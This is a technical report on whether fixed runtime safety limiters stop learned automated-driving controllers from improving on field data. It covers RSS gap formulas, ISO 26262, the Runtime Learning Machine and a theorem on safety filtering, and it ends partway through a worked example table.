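# Runtime safety limiters and learning from field data in automated driving

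## What a runtime limiter is and why it might prevent learning

Automated driving systems use machine learning for tasks that are hard to write out as rules, such as recognising a pedestrian in a camera image or judging how closely to follow another car. Many designs also include a runtime limiter, a separate safety mechanism that checks the learned software's commands while the car drives and overrides those that could lead to a crash. Engineers value limiters because their rules are simple and do not change. But some people suspect that these fixed rules also prevent the learned software from improving with experience.

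The running example is a cruise controller for motorways. Its core is a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from numerical weights adjusted by training on example data. The network takes the car's own speed, the distance to the car ahead and that car's speed as inputs, and outputs an acceleration, which is negative for braking. The network is the *learned function*, meaning the part of the driving system whose behaviour comes from training data. In other cars, the learned function may be a perception network or a driving policy that also steers.

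A limiter runs alongside the network and enforces a single rule, a minimum safe gap. Many times a second, it compares the measured gap with that minimum. While the gap is large enough, the network's command passes unchanged to the engine and brakes. When the gap is too small, the limiter replaces any command milder than firm braking with firm braking. The *safety envelope* is the set of states and commands that the limiter allows. An *intervention* is one occasion on which the limiter changes or replaces the learned function's proposed command.

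Limiters differ in what they substitute for a rejected command. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) describes a monitor that checks each action of a neural car controller against a formula backed by a proof, and a fallback controller that supplies the action when the check fails. It also describes a milder variant for networks that rank several possible actions, in which the limiter removes the unsafe ones and the car takes the highest-ranked action that remains. Limiters also appear in the literature as safety filters, shields, safety cages and safety monitors, but the technical distinctions between these terms matter little here.

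### The minimum gap

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, set out Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical version of the ordinary duty to drive with reasonable care. The three worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology. Their rule for following another car starts from a bad case: the car ahead brakes hard, and the follower goes on accelerating until it reacts. A gap is safe if the two cars still do not touch. The smallest such gap is

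$$d_{\min} = \max\left\{0,\; v_r\,\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}\,a_{\text{max,accel}}\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\,a_{\text{max,accel}})^2}{2\,a_{\text{min,brake}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2\,a_{\text{max,brake}}}\right\}$$

where

- $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and the front car;
- $\rho$ is the response time of the rear car;
- $a_{\text{max,accel}}$ is the most that the rear car accelerates during the response time;
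- $a_{\text{min,brake}}$ is the least braking that the rear car delivers once it has responded;
- $a_{\text{max,brake}}$ is the hardest braking that the rule expects of the front car.

The first three terms add up to the distance the follower covers before it stops, and the last term subtracts the distance the leader covers. Comparing stopping points is enough because, under the rule, the follower brakes more gently than the leader. After their speeds become equal, the leader is the slower car and the gap only shrinks, so the gap is smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped.

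If both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) and the follower accelerates at 2 m/s² during a response time of 0.5 s, it covers 15.25 m and reaches 31 m/s before it brakes. If it then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 120.1 m to stop. The leader, braking at its maximum of 8 m/s², needs 56.25 m. The minimum gap is therefore about 79 m. If the follower is assumed to brake at 6 m/s² instead, with the same road, traffic and network, its braking distance falls to 80.1 m and the minimum gap roughly halves, to 39 m.

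The braking assumption therefore affects what counts as an intervention. Suppose the cars are 60 m apart and the network proposes to hold its speed. The proposal passes under the 6 m/s² assumption but fails under the 4 m/s² assumption, in which case RSS requires the follower, after its response time, to brake at 4 m/s² or harder until the gap is safe again. The required gap also changes with the speeds of the two cars, so a "fixed" limiter is one whose formula and constants stay the same, even though the distance it enforces varies.

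In this formula, a larger $a_{\text{max,brake}}$ is more cautious but requires a longer gap. If it grows without bound, the follower must treat every car ahead as if it stood still, which means a gap of 135 m in the example with the weaker brakes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that traffic could not flow normally under that assumption, and they want regulators to set reasonable values.

A limiter can use simpler rules than RSS. In *Weakly Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Highway Driving via Virtual Safety Cages*, Kuutti, Bowden and Fallah (2021) applied two such rules to a learned car-following controller in simulation. One uses time headway, the gap divided by the follower's speed. It imposes no braking above 1.6 s, a fifth of full braking at 1.6 s, half at 1.0 s and full braking at 0.5 s. The other uses time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed, and starts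 to act at 2.5 s. The car applies the strongest braking set by either rule or by the network. Each rule covers cases the other misses. For example, when two cars travel nose to tail at equal speed, the gap is not closing, so only the headway rule detects the danger. At 30 m/s, the 1.6 s threshold corresponds to a gap of 48 m, which is between the two RSS gaps.

### Why carmakers add limiters

A carmaker would have little need of a limiter if it could prove the cruise network safe, but the way the industry assures software makes that difficult. Under ISO 26262, the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles, developers analyse the hazards of each function and assign it an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, with the most rigorous development and testing at D. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018) explains that the level combines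 the probability of exposure to the hazard, the driver's ability to control it and the severity of the outcome. Functions below level A need only ordinary quality management (QM).

The standard's methods suit code that people write and can read. Reviewers inspect the source, and testers check that their tests have exercised all of it. A large network may consist of hundreds of millions of weights, and Borg and colleagues conclude that source review and exhaustive coverage testing do not apply to it. Demonstrating safety through test driving is also impractical. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that evidence for a fatality rate of one in a billion hours, a thousandth of their figure for human drivers, would take about thirty billion miles, and changing a single line of the planning software would mean driving them again.

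The minimum-gap rule, by contrast, is one formula with a few inputs, and people can prove things about it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show by induction that a follower that obeys the rule never hits the car ahead, as long as that car brakes no harder than $a_{\text{max,brake}}$ and does not roll backwards. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies the rule for cars travelling in the same direction. Neither proof involves the network, so neither depends on what the network has learned.

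ISO 26262 lets developers divide safety requirements between the simple limiter and the complicated function it guards. This is called ASIL decomposition, which *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (2026) describes as a way to lower safety requirements through redundancy and diversity. If the limiter meets the demanding integrity level, the function can meet a lower one.

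The two parts have to be independent. If the limiter measured the gap using the same camera network as the cruise controller, it would repeat that network's mistakes, even with a sound formula. *Certified Control* (2021) argues that a classic monitor, which forms its own picture of the surroundings, is unlikely to have all the properties that self-driving cars require. It proposes instead that the main controller submit evidence that each action is safe, and that the monitor check this evidence. ISO 26262 covers faulty hardware and software bugs, but not a badly chosen gap, which a limiter can enforce while working exactly as specified.

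### From safety cages to monitoring limiters

Heckemann, Gesell and colleagues (2011) introduced "adaptive software safety cages" in *Safe automotive software*, when ISO 26262 was about to appear. They were concerned with driver-assistance software in general, and warned that certifying functions built on complex algorithms could be very complex or even impossible. A cage would make formal verification possible and reduce the safety requirements on the control system. As Borg and colleagues describe the design, the cage continuously monitors sensor input and divides operation into valid and invalid areas. When the function is about to enter the invalid area, the cage triggers a safe reaction, such as an emergency stop or a reduced mode of operation. The control function could stay at QM while the cage met a higher ASIL.

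Later work applied the cage to neural networks and widened what it checks. Shafaei, Kugele and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, proposed "monitoring limiters" for a learned manoeuvre planner. One tests the planner's inputs and outputs against explicit constraints, such as the rule about which side to overtake on. Another compares each input with the training data and rejects it if it lies too far away. This second limiter checks whether the network has any basis for judging the scene in front of it, whereas a 2011-style cage reacts to where the car is heading. If a check fails, the car enters a fail-safe mode in which it slows down, stops or hands control to the driver. These were design sketches without experiments.

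### Two meanings of "out of envelope"

Engineers can call an event "out of envelope" for either of two reasons. A *limit breach* is a proposed command that would leave the safety envelope. A *novel situation* is a scene unlike those covered in training and testing, whether or not any limit is breached. Cheng, Gulati and Yan (2019), in *Architecting Dependable Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems*, sort runtime monitors in much the same way. Some check behaviour against a precise specification. Others measure distance from the training data, because nobody can write such a specification for a task like recognising objects. One such method stores the patterns of active and inactive neurons that the training data produce, and rejects the network's decision on the road if the current pattern is not among them.

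A limit breach and an unfamiliar scene can each occur without the other. For example, a car may be on a dry motorway in daylight, in traffic that is common in the training recordings. If its network learned from human drivers who follow at 35 m, it will propose the same distance, and a limiter that requires 39 m will intervene even though the scene is familiar.

*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) gives an example of the reverse case: the yellow tape around an emergency scene. A perception system might classify the tape as flimsy plastic that poses no collision threat and miss that it is a warning to keep out. If there is no car ahead, the minimum-gap rule does not apply, and the cruise controller drives on without violating any limit.

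A design from Clausthal University of Technology uses a separate component for each meaning. *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving* (Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues, 2023) describes the original dependability cage, in which a "qualitative monitor" detects violations of the safety requirements and a "quantitative monitor" detects driving situations that were not tested at design time. Both record to a database that developers use to improve tests and training data. The version that the team built for a parcel-delivery project omitted the quantitative monitor, so it could detect an obstacle in the vehicle's braking path or a blurred camera image but could not flag a scene as unfamiliar. Detecting novelty is also the harder task. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* describes recognising safety-relevant features that their training did not capture as a fundamental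 challenge for learned systems.

### The argument that limiters prevent learning

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) write in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that researchers often regard safety filters as a hindrance to learning. They dispute this belief with a theorem about sufficiently permissive filters. This report's own reconstruction of the worry, for cars already on the road, has four premises. *Field data* here means recordings from vehicles in use by customers or in commercial service.

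1. To improve from field data, the learned function must change after deployment.
2. A limiter keeps the learned function from behaviour that it must try in order to improve.
3. An intervention erases the outcome that the learned function would have learned from.
4. Fixed limits hold a better system to what the old one could do.

The conclusion is that a car with a fixed runtime limiter cannot improve from what happens to it on the road.

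Premise 1 rests on the idea that experience helps a network only if it changes something in the network. If a cruise controller's weights never change after it leaves the factory, it will follow other cars the same way in its tenth year as in its first week, however much data it has recorded.

Premise 2 draws on reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score for the results and shifts towards the actions that score well. Perhaps a 60 m gap at 30 m/s would make driving in dense traffic smoother than a longer gap would. The controller could find this out by keeping a 60 m gap for a while, but a limiter that enforces a minimum of 79 m would prevent it from doing so.

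Premise 3 concerns the record left after the limiter acts. At 60 m the network proposes to hold its speed, but the limiter brakes. The recording shows a car that braked and came to no harm. It does not show whether holding speed would have led to a near miss or an uneventful drive. Oh and colleagues mention a related problem from earlier studies of control systems, in which a policy that does not account for the filter may keep proposing the same unsafe actions, so the filter overrides it repeatedly and the system oscillates.

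Premise 4 shifts the complaint from learning to using what has been learned. Suppose a new version of the system reacts in 0.2 s instead of 0.5 s. With the weaker brakes, the RSS formula would then allow a gap of about 65 m, but a limiter that still contains the old response time would keep enforcing 79 m, so the faster reaction would not shorten the gap. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) describes the extreme case, in which the monitor is so restrictive that every input triggers a warning and the network is safe but performs badly. The premise is limited to fixed limits because other kinds exist, at least in simulated driving, where *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a safety threshold that adapts at runtime.

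Premises 2 and 3 describe separate ways a limiter could deprive the learned function of experience, so a reader who rejects one still has to deal with the other. Premise 4 would apply even to a system that had already learned all it needed. The other three premises depend on premise 1, which places the learning after the car has left the factory. The wording of premise 1 leaves open whether the change has to take place inside the car.

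## Learning inside the vehicle and learning from the fleet

Premise 1 is correct that the learned function has to change after deployment, but the change doesn't have to happen inside the car. "Self-adaptation" can refer to at least four kinds of change, and only one of them involves changing the network's weights on the road.

### Four kinds of adaptation

| Kind | What changes | When | Who checks it | What the limiter does meanwhile |
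|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter tuning | A few settings, within a validated range | While the car drives | Developers, who test the whole range before release | Applies the same rule at every setting |
| Mode switching | Which of several finished networks is in control | While the car drives | Developers, who test each network and the change-over before release | Applies the same rule to whichever network is in control |
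| Onboard learning | The network's weights | While the car is in service | Software in the car, if anything does | Guards against bad updates, and may supply training examples |
| Offline retraining | The network's weights, in a new version | Between releases | Developers, before release | Guards the old version until the new one replaces it |

In the cruise controller, parameter tuning could mean adjusting the preferred headway between 2.7 and 3.5 s to suit the driver. At 30 m/s, this gives a gap of 81 to 105 m, above the 79 m minimum. For mode switching, the car could carry two trained networks, one for all weather conditions and one that keeps shorter gaps on dry roads.

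*Onboard learning* means changing the learned function's parameters, such as a neural network's weights, inside the vehicle while it is in service. In *offline retraining*, developers train a new version on collected data away from the road, then release it to vehicles with its parameters fixed. Every vehicle with that version has the same network until the next release.

Tuning and switching can better adapt a car to its driver or its road, but they only select among behaviours that the developers shipped. If neither cruise network can handle a motorcycle that cuts in, switching between them will not help. A new behaviour has to come from onboard learning or offline retraining.

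### Diemert and Weber's taxonomy

The amount of evidence a change needs depends on what it can affect and whether developers can assess it in advance. Diemert and Weber (2022), in *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems*, use these two criteria to sort adaptations into four types, and list what the safety case must show for each. A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. They divide a self-adaptive system into a managed system, which does the work, and a managing system, which monitors the managed system and changes its configuration. Their running example is a water heater that becomes hazardous if the outgoing water stays above 90 °C for more than two seconds.

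A Type 0 adaptation does not affect any safety-critical function. Developers have to argue this once in the safety case, at design time, and the safety case does not change afterwards. The argument can rely on an independent safety monitor. In the heater example, the monitor would close a valve and cut the power within two seconds of the water exceeding 90 °C, whatever the controller was doing.

Type I adaptations affect safety-critical functions, but developers define every configuration before deployment and show that each one is safe in all the conditions the system is meant for. The heater might have ten such controller settings. A continuous range of settings is also allowed if the evidence covers all of it. The safety case, which also stays fixed, must show that the managing system applies only these configurations and that switching between them is safe.

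In Type II, developers again define the configurations in advance, but each is safe only under extra conditions. An aggressive heater setting might be safe only when the incoming water flows fast and is colder than 2 °C. The safety case therefore has to change during operation. It must record the conditions, show that they currently hold, and show that the system handles violations safely or that they are acceptably unlikely. Each adaptation may only add conditions.

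Type III covers cases where developers cannot define the configurations in advance, such as a water heater whose managing system changes the weights of a neural network. In Diemert and Weber's example, the heater runs each candidate network through a set of simulations and installs it only if it passes. The heater then tracks how long the water stays within 5% of the temperature limit, and resets the controller if the total exceeds, for example, 60 seconds in an hour. The safety case must justify this test procedure in advance and add its results as new evidence. Some doubt remains about whether an installed network is safe, because automated tests have limits.

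Whether a system uses machine learning does not determine the type. Learning that picks among ten proven heater settings is still Type I.

For the cruise controller, tuning the headway is Type I if developers show that every value in the range is safe. Switching to the dry-road network is Type II because that network is safe only on dry roads. Switching back when it rains fits the criteria poorly, because it removes a condition and they only allow conditions to be added. Offline retraining falls outside the taxonomy because people make the change and can revise the safety case before any car receives the new version.

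Onboard learning appears to be Type III unless a limiter independent of the network prevents every hazard the network could cause. With such a limiter, changes to the weights no longer affect safety, so onboard learning becomes Type 0. A fixed limiter would then make onboard learning easier to justify.

The minimum-gap limiter falls short of this because it never overrides braking. If a network learned to brake hard when the road ahead is clear, the limiter would pass every command, and the braking could cause a rear-end crash. Onboard learning therefore remains Type III unless another mechanism covers that hazard. The taxonomy is largely untested. Diemert and Weber illustrate it only with the water heater, and they acknowledge that this example does not show it works for other systems.

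### The Runtime Learning Machine

Robotics researchers have built systems that learn while protected by a limiter. *Runtime Learning Machine* (Cao, Mao et al., 2025) combines a learning controller (the "student"), a verified physics-based controller (the "teacher") and a coordinator that switches between them. The teacher and coordinator together form a runtime limiter. The design builds on Simplex, an older architecture in which a simple, trusted controller backs up a complex one, and adds a way for the student to train on the teacher's actions.

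The system's state $s$ is a list of deviations from a target. For a cruise controller, these could be the errors in gap and speed. Fixed limits on the state define a safety set, and inside it lies a smaller safety envelope:

$$s^\top P\, s \le 1$$

The matrix $P$ sets the envelope's shape. The left-hand side is 0 at the target and 1 at the edge of the envelope.

1. The student computes an action by adding a learned term to a fixed feedback term. Its reward is the fall in $s^\top P s$ from one step to the next, plus a term for qualities such as low energy use or a smooth ride.
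2. The coordinator checks the state at every step. When $s^\top P s$ rises above 1, it gives control to the teacher for a set number of steps.
3. The teacher updates its physics model with the latest sensor reading and computes a control rule from it, which takes 0.01 to 0.04 s. The rule steers towards a point inside the envelope that is closer than the final target.
4. While the teacher is in control, the system stores the teacher's action as training data in place of the student's, together with the matching reward.
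5. The student then takes over again. Its training continues throughout, on random samples of the stored steps.

Cao and colleagues prove that the teacher keeps the state inside the safety set as long as the error in its physics model stays within a bound and the sensors, computers and mechanical parts work. The proof does not depend on the student's weights, so they can change freely.

Step 4 is also relevant to premise 3. The student receives an example of a safe action in a situation where it was about to fail, although it receives no information about what its own action would have led to.

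### What the experiments found

Cao and colleagues first tested the Runtime Learning Machine on a simulated cart that balances a pole. They pre-trained the student, then gave the cart friction outside the range used in pre-training and added random disturbances. They compared the system with two reinforcement-learning methods designed for safety, CLF-DRL and Phy-DRL, each tested alone and with a conventional Simplex backup. Only the Runtime Learning Machine stayed inside the safety set during the first episode from the two starting points they plotted.

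They tested what the student had learned by switching off the teacher and starting the cart from ten random states. By episode 5 the student kept the system inside the safety set, and by episode 20 it kept the system inside the smaller envelope. With the teacher on, the teacher rarely intervened after about 15 episodes.

Cao and colleagues also used a real four-legged robot, the Unitree A1. The student had trained in simulation to walk at 0.6 m/s, but the target on the real robot was 0.35 m/s. The speed had to stay within 0.3 m/s of its target, and the body height within 0.15 m of its target. The baselines were a Phy-DRL controller with fixed weights and a copy that kept training on the robot without a teacher. They report that pre-training in simulation did not keep the robot safe, while their design did. After 20 episodes of 15 s, or five minutes of walking, the student walked safely with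 the teacher switched off.

A third test used a simulated Unitree Go2 robot on uneven, icy ground, with a student pre-trained for the A1 on flat ground. Most of the evidence from this test is video. An earlier conference submission of *Runtime Learning Machine* also lists a two-dimensional quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. None of the experiments involved a car, and the training ran on a desktop computer.

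### Later versions

The student and teacher design first appeared in *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine* (2024), and members of the group have since revised it twice. In *Real-DRL*, Mao, Cai and Sha (2025) activate the teacher at an inner boundary, which leaves a buffer for computation and actuator delays. They store the teacher's actions separately, and the student trains on more of them as the system gets closer to its limits, because near-failures are rare in ordinary operation.

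Mao and colleagues compared Real-DRL with other methods on a simulated four-legged robot that had to cross rough, icy ground with obstacles. With each of the four competing learning methods, two of which had a backup controller, the robot still fell or hit something after at most two waypoints, following 4,500 training episodes. With Real-DRL's teacher alone, the robot reached four waypoints in 55.5 s and used 26.8 kJ. It also reached four waypoints with the student and teacher together, but took 45.3 s and used 21.7 kJ, nearly a fifth less time and energy.

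The student outperformed the teacher while the teacher still guarded it, which counts against the claim that a limiter prevents learning. The comparison gives one figure per method with no measure of spread, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Mao and colleagues also concede that the bound on model error may not hold in unpredictable environments. They add a mechanism that monitors the error and compensates when it grows too large.

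In *Cognitively-Grounded On-Device Runtime Learning for Ground Robots in Unknown Physical Environments*, Cai, Mao and Lebiere (2026) moved perception, learning and control onto a small computer carried by the robot. The safety controller runs on the main processor and computes 200 actions a second, while the learning controller runs on the graphics processor and acts 20 times a second. Near the safety limits, the system blends the learning controller's action with actions that the safety controller took in similar situations. The experiments used a four-legged robot in a real forest and an off-road vehicle in a simulated forest, but no real car.

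### Arguments for and against onboard learning in cars

The main argument for onboard learning is that simulators leave things out. A robot in a forest may meet ground that nobody modelled and have no connection to send data or receive a new neural network. If it can adapt in five minutes, it can finish a job it would otherwise have to abandon.

The argument for onboard learning is weaker for cars. Most cars can upload recordings and download updates, and a situation that one car meets, such as a motorcycle cutting in, will probably happen to others. A fleet meets rare events far more often than any single car, so a network should learn more from the combined data. Onboard learning still has an advantage where the need is local and urgent, although tuning parameters may be enough for something like worn brakes.

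One objection to learning inside the vehicle is that each car would drift away from the version that the developers tested. *ContinualDrive* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence about how far. Li and colleagues updated two trained driving planners offline on seven groups of recorded scenes, one group after another, and scored them in simulated driving, where higher scores are better. One planner, Diffusion Planner, started at 0.823. When they trained small added modules and left the original weights unchanged, its score fell to 0.318 with the groups in one order and 0.776 in the reverse order. Two cars that met the same scenes in a different order could therefore end up driving very differently.

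The same experiment bears on forgetting, the loss of old skills as a network learns new ones. Before the updates, Diffusion Planner passed 48 of 56 test scenes. After the run that ended at 0.318, it failed 28 of those 48 and passed only two that it had failed before. Replay, which mixes stored examples from earlier groups into the training, is a partial remedy. With it, the final scores were 0.828 and 0.786 in the two orders. But across the 24 main runs, no update method measurably improved on the original planner in simulated driving.

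Li and colleagues made all their updates offline, so forgetting can happen without onboard learning. Developers working offline can keep the old version if they see a score of 0.318, but a car that learns on board may already be driving with the new weights.

The lack of a test before use is therefore a more serious objection. The car could run the tests itself, as in the Type III water heater, but a test that needs little computation can mislead. The final version of the second planner, PlanTF, predicted recorded trajectories more accurately than the original in 6 of 12 runs, yet it drove worse in simulation in all 12. An onboard test would have to simulate driving, and it could cover only the scenes stored in the car.

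Another way to guard against a bad update is to rely on the limiter, as the Runtime Learning Machine does. It has no test that new weights must pass, and the teacher steps in if the student drives the system out of the envelope. This is a good approach for the hazards that the limiter covers. A minimum-gap limiter, for example, would protect the car ahead from a badly updated cruise network, but not the car behind.

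Corrupted data is also harder to catch when a car learns onboard. If a bent bracket made the radar overstate every gap by 5 m, an onboard learner would train on the wrong distances without anyone noticing, whereas developers who compare many cars might spot the faulty one. A limiter with its own sensor would still enforce 79 m, but one that shared the radar would allow a true gap of 74 m. Cao and colleagues report that the simulated Go2 stayed safe when they added noise to its sensor readings. However, their proof assumes working sensors, and a constant error is harder to detect than noise.

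### Where production cars learn

None of this research establishes whether any production car changes the weights of its driving network on board. Answering that would take documents from carmakers and robotaxi operators. Li and colleagues define an update after deployment as offline training on newly logged data and exclude learning in the vehicle, but this describes their benchmark, not industry practice.

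The verdict on premise 1 is the same whether the system learns inside the vehicle or is retrained offline, because both change the learned function. The results of Li and colleagues suggest that a retrained version may be worse than the one it replaces.

Two parts of the tension arise only with onboard learning. Cars diverge from the tested version, and new weights can control a car before anyone has checked them. Premise 2 also applies most strongly to onboard learning, because a fixed network does not experiment on the road, with or without a limiter. Forgetting and corrupted data affect offline retraining too, but developers have a chance to catch them before release. Offline training neither reveals the outcomes that interventions prevent (premise 3) nor updates old limits (premise 4).

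## Whether a limiter lowers the performance a learner can reach

According to premise 2, a limiter prevents the learned function from trying behaviour it needs to try to improve. The premise concerns reinforcement learning, which developers can use in the car or, between releases, in a simulator. Leaving the limiter on in the simulator restricts what the learner can try, but switching it off means the learner trains for a car that will behave differently on the road.

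The standard model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. At each step the system is in a state $s$ and the learner takes an action $a$. The learner then receives a reward $r(s,a)$, and the system moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on $s$ and $a$. For the cruise controller, the state could be the gap and the two cars' speeds, the action an acceleration, and the reward a score for a smooth ride at a convenient distance. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The learner looks for the policy with the highest expected return, $\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

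### The filtered process

Oh and colleagues add a set of failure states to this model, such as those in which the car touches another car. A policy is acceptable only if it has zero probability of ever entering a failure state, however much reward it would earn. They call the extended model a safety-critical Markov decision process. More common formulations limit the expected penalty for failures, which still allows a rare catastrophe.

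A safe action must avoid states from which failure is inevitable, as well as the failure states themselves. A car doing 30 m/s that is 5 m behind a stationary lorry has not crashed yet, but no command can prevent a crash. Oh and colleagues therefore define $\Omega^*$, the largest set of states from which some policy can avoid failure for ever. They prove that from any state outside $\Omega^*$, no fixed policy can rule out a later failure. An action is safe in state $s$ if every possible next state is inside $\Omega^*$, and $\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)$ is the set of these actions.

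A *permissive limiter* intervenes only when the proposed command would make a later failure unavoidable, or at least impossible to rule out. Oh and colleagues call the ideal version a perfect safety filter. It is a function $\phi$ that takes the state and the proposed action and returns the action that the system executes, with two properties:

- $\phi(s,a)$ is in $\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)$ for every proposal $a$;
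- $\phi(s,a) = a$ whenever $a$ is already in $\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)$.

The filtered process is the original process with this filter between the learner and the system. When the learner proposes $a$, it receives the reward for $\phi(s,a)$, and the system moves to the state that $\phi(s,a)$ leads to. The theorem has three parts:

1. Learning is safe. Whatever policies the algorithm produces during training, the system never leaves $\Omega^*$.
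2. Learning still converges. An algorithm that converges on ordinary Markov decision processes with fixed rules and bounded rewards also converges on the filtered one.
3. The filter costs nothing in the long run. If a policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return in the filtered process, then the same policy, run through the same filter, comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best return that any safe policy can achieve.

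The comparison in part 3 is with the best *safe* policy. A reckless policy might score higher, but no limiter could allow it and still enforce safety.

### Why the filter costs nothing

The proof treats the filter as part of the environment.

1. Training starts inside $\Omega^*$, and the filter only executes actions that keep the system there. By induction, the system stays inside at every step, which gives part 1.
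2. The filter never changes, so the filtered process also has fixed rules. To the learning algorithm, an override is a fact about the car, like the strength of its brakes. An existing convergence proof therefore applies to the filtered process without changes, which gives part 2.
3. As the learner's proposals range over all actions, the executed actions range over exactly the safe ones. Every safe proposal passes unchanged, and every unsafe one becomes some safe action. The best score over all proposals is therefore the same as the best score over safe actions:

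$$\sup_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \left\{ r(s,\phi(s,a)) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[V(s') \mid s,\phi(s,a)\right] \right\} = \sup_{a \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)} \left\{ r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[V(s') \mid s,a\right] \right\}$$

4. Here $V(s')$ is the value of the next state, meaning the return that the system can expect from there. The optimal values of the filtered process satisfy an equation built from the left-hand side, and those of the safety-critical process satisfy one built from the right-hand side. The two equations are the same and have only one solution, because $\gamma$ is below 1. The best achievable returns are therefore equal.
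5. Running the learned policy through the filter produces the same actions and rewards as in training, so its return carries over too. This gives part 3.

The learner needs no information about the filter for this. It can attempt any action, and the filter blocks only behaviour that no safe policy could use.

### Whether a car meets the assumptions

The theorem requires a perfect filter, which nobody can compute for most driving. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022), in *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*, point out that maximally permissive enforcement is undecidable in general for systems in continuous space and time, so no algorithm can work it out in every case. Exact numerical methods can handle simple systems, but Oh and colleagues put their practical limit at about six continuous state variables. Following one car on a straight road takes three, while a junction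 with several cars and cyclists takes far more.

Even with correct constants, the RSS limiter is slightly too strict. At 30 m/s it requires a 39 m gap, which allows for acceleration during the response time. A car that held its speed for the half-second response time and then braked at 6 m/s² would need only about 34 m. At a gap of 36 m, a perfect filter could let the network hold its speed, but RSS would reject that proposal.

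A further difficulty is that $\Omega^*$ must contain at least one state. If the model includes everything that other drivers could physically do, such as swerving in 5 m ahead and braking, there may be no state on a busy motorway from which the car can rule out a crash. RSS avoids this problem by assuming limits on how others behave, such as a maximum braking rate for the car ahead. A limiter for real traffic can therefore be perfect only relative to such assumptions.

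The dynamics and rewards must also stay the same over time. Rain lengthens braking distances, but this assumption still holds if the model includes road friction in the state and the car can measure it. Slow changes are harder to include. Tyres wear, and human drivers may learn to cut in front of automated cars that always yield. The assumption seems reasonable over the months between two releases but doubtful over the life of a car.

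Training has to start from safe states, which is easy to arrange in a simulator. On the road, a driver might switch on cruise control 20 m behind another car at 30 m/s. The manufacturer can prevent the system from engaging until the gap is safe.

Finally, part 3 applies only if the policy runs through the same filter in training and in use. A carmaker can meet this condition by putting the production limiter in its simulator. If one of the limiter's constants later changes, the policy may no longer be the best one for the car.

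Part 2 preserves only the guarantee the algorithm already had, including conditions such as trying enough actions in enough states. Such guarantees are strongest for small problems in which the algorithm can store a separate value for every state and action. For a large driving network, the theorem shows that a good limiter does not lower the best achievable performance, but it does not show that training will reach that performance.

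### The Safety Gymnasium experiments

Oh and colleagues tested the theorem in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks for research on safe reinforcement learning. They used its "Car", a small robot with two driven wheels. In the Goal task, the robot had to reach a fixed point without hitting four pillars or crossing a square wall. In the Circle task, it had to drive along a circle as fast as possible inside a square wall.

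The robot trained with two approximate filters. Both used a fallback policy trained only to avoid failure and a learned estimate of how safe each state is. The value-based filter overrode the robot when this estimate indicated danger. The rollout-based filter simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the simulated robot stopped without a violation.

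Oh and colleagues compared the filtered runs with two methods that had no filter. One was soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm they also used for the filtered runs. In the unfiltered runs, an episode ended at the first violation, so the robot lost any further reward. The other was constrained policy optimization (CPO), which limits the expected cost of violations. Each method had five runs with different random seeds and was limited to 100,000 steps on Goal or 150,000 on Circle.

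The rollout-based filter had no violations in either task. The value-based filter had some, because its estimate contained errors, but fewer than either unfiltered method. On Goal, the two filters gave nearly identical returns. CPO did much worse within the budget and caught up only after longer training. On Circle, the rollout-based filter learned fastest and achieved clearly higher returns than every other method, including CPO after extra training.

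These results agree with the theorem, and the Circle result also shows that a filter can help a learner reach the best safe return sooner, although it cannot raise that return. In the Circle task, the fastest driving takes the robot close to the wall. Oh and colleagues suggest that the filter removed the attempts that would have hit the wall, so more of the training data came from useful driving.

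The violation counts cover only the training of the task policies. They leave out any failures during the safety policy's training, which took two million steps, 13 to 20 times the budget for a task. One filter can serve many tasks, so the extra training may be worthwhile. The rollout-based filter also relies on a stopped robot being safe, which is true in these tasks but not for a car that stops in a motorway lane.

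### When the limiter is too tight

The argument fails at step 3 if the limiter rejects some safe actions. The executed actions then cover only part of $\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)$, and the best action may be among those rejected.

Suppose the cruise controller's limiter enforces a minimum gap of 79 m at 30 m/s because somebody entered the figures for weak brakes, while the car's actual brakes make 39 m safe. For simplicity, the learner chooses a target gap in steady traffic instead of an acceleration. Its score is 100 minus the difference in metres between the executed gap and 50 m, which is the best compromise between comfort and traffic flow in this invented example.

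| Proposed gap | Executed gap, 79 m limiter | Score | Executed gap, 39 m limiter | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 m | 95 m | 55 | 95 m | 55 |
| 79 m | 79 m | 71 | 79 m | 71 |
| 60 m | 79 m | 71 | 60 m | 90 |
| 50 m | 79 m | 71 | 50 m | 100 |
| 30 m | 79 m | 71 | 39 m | 89 |

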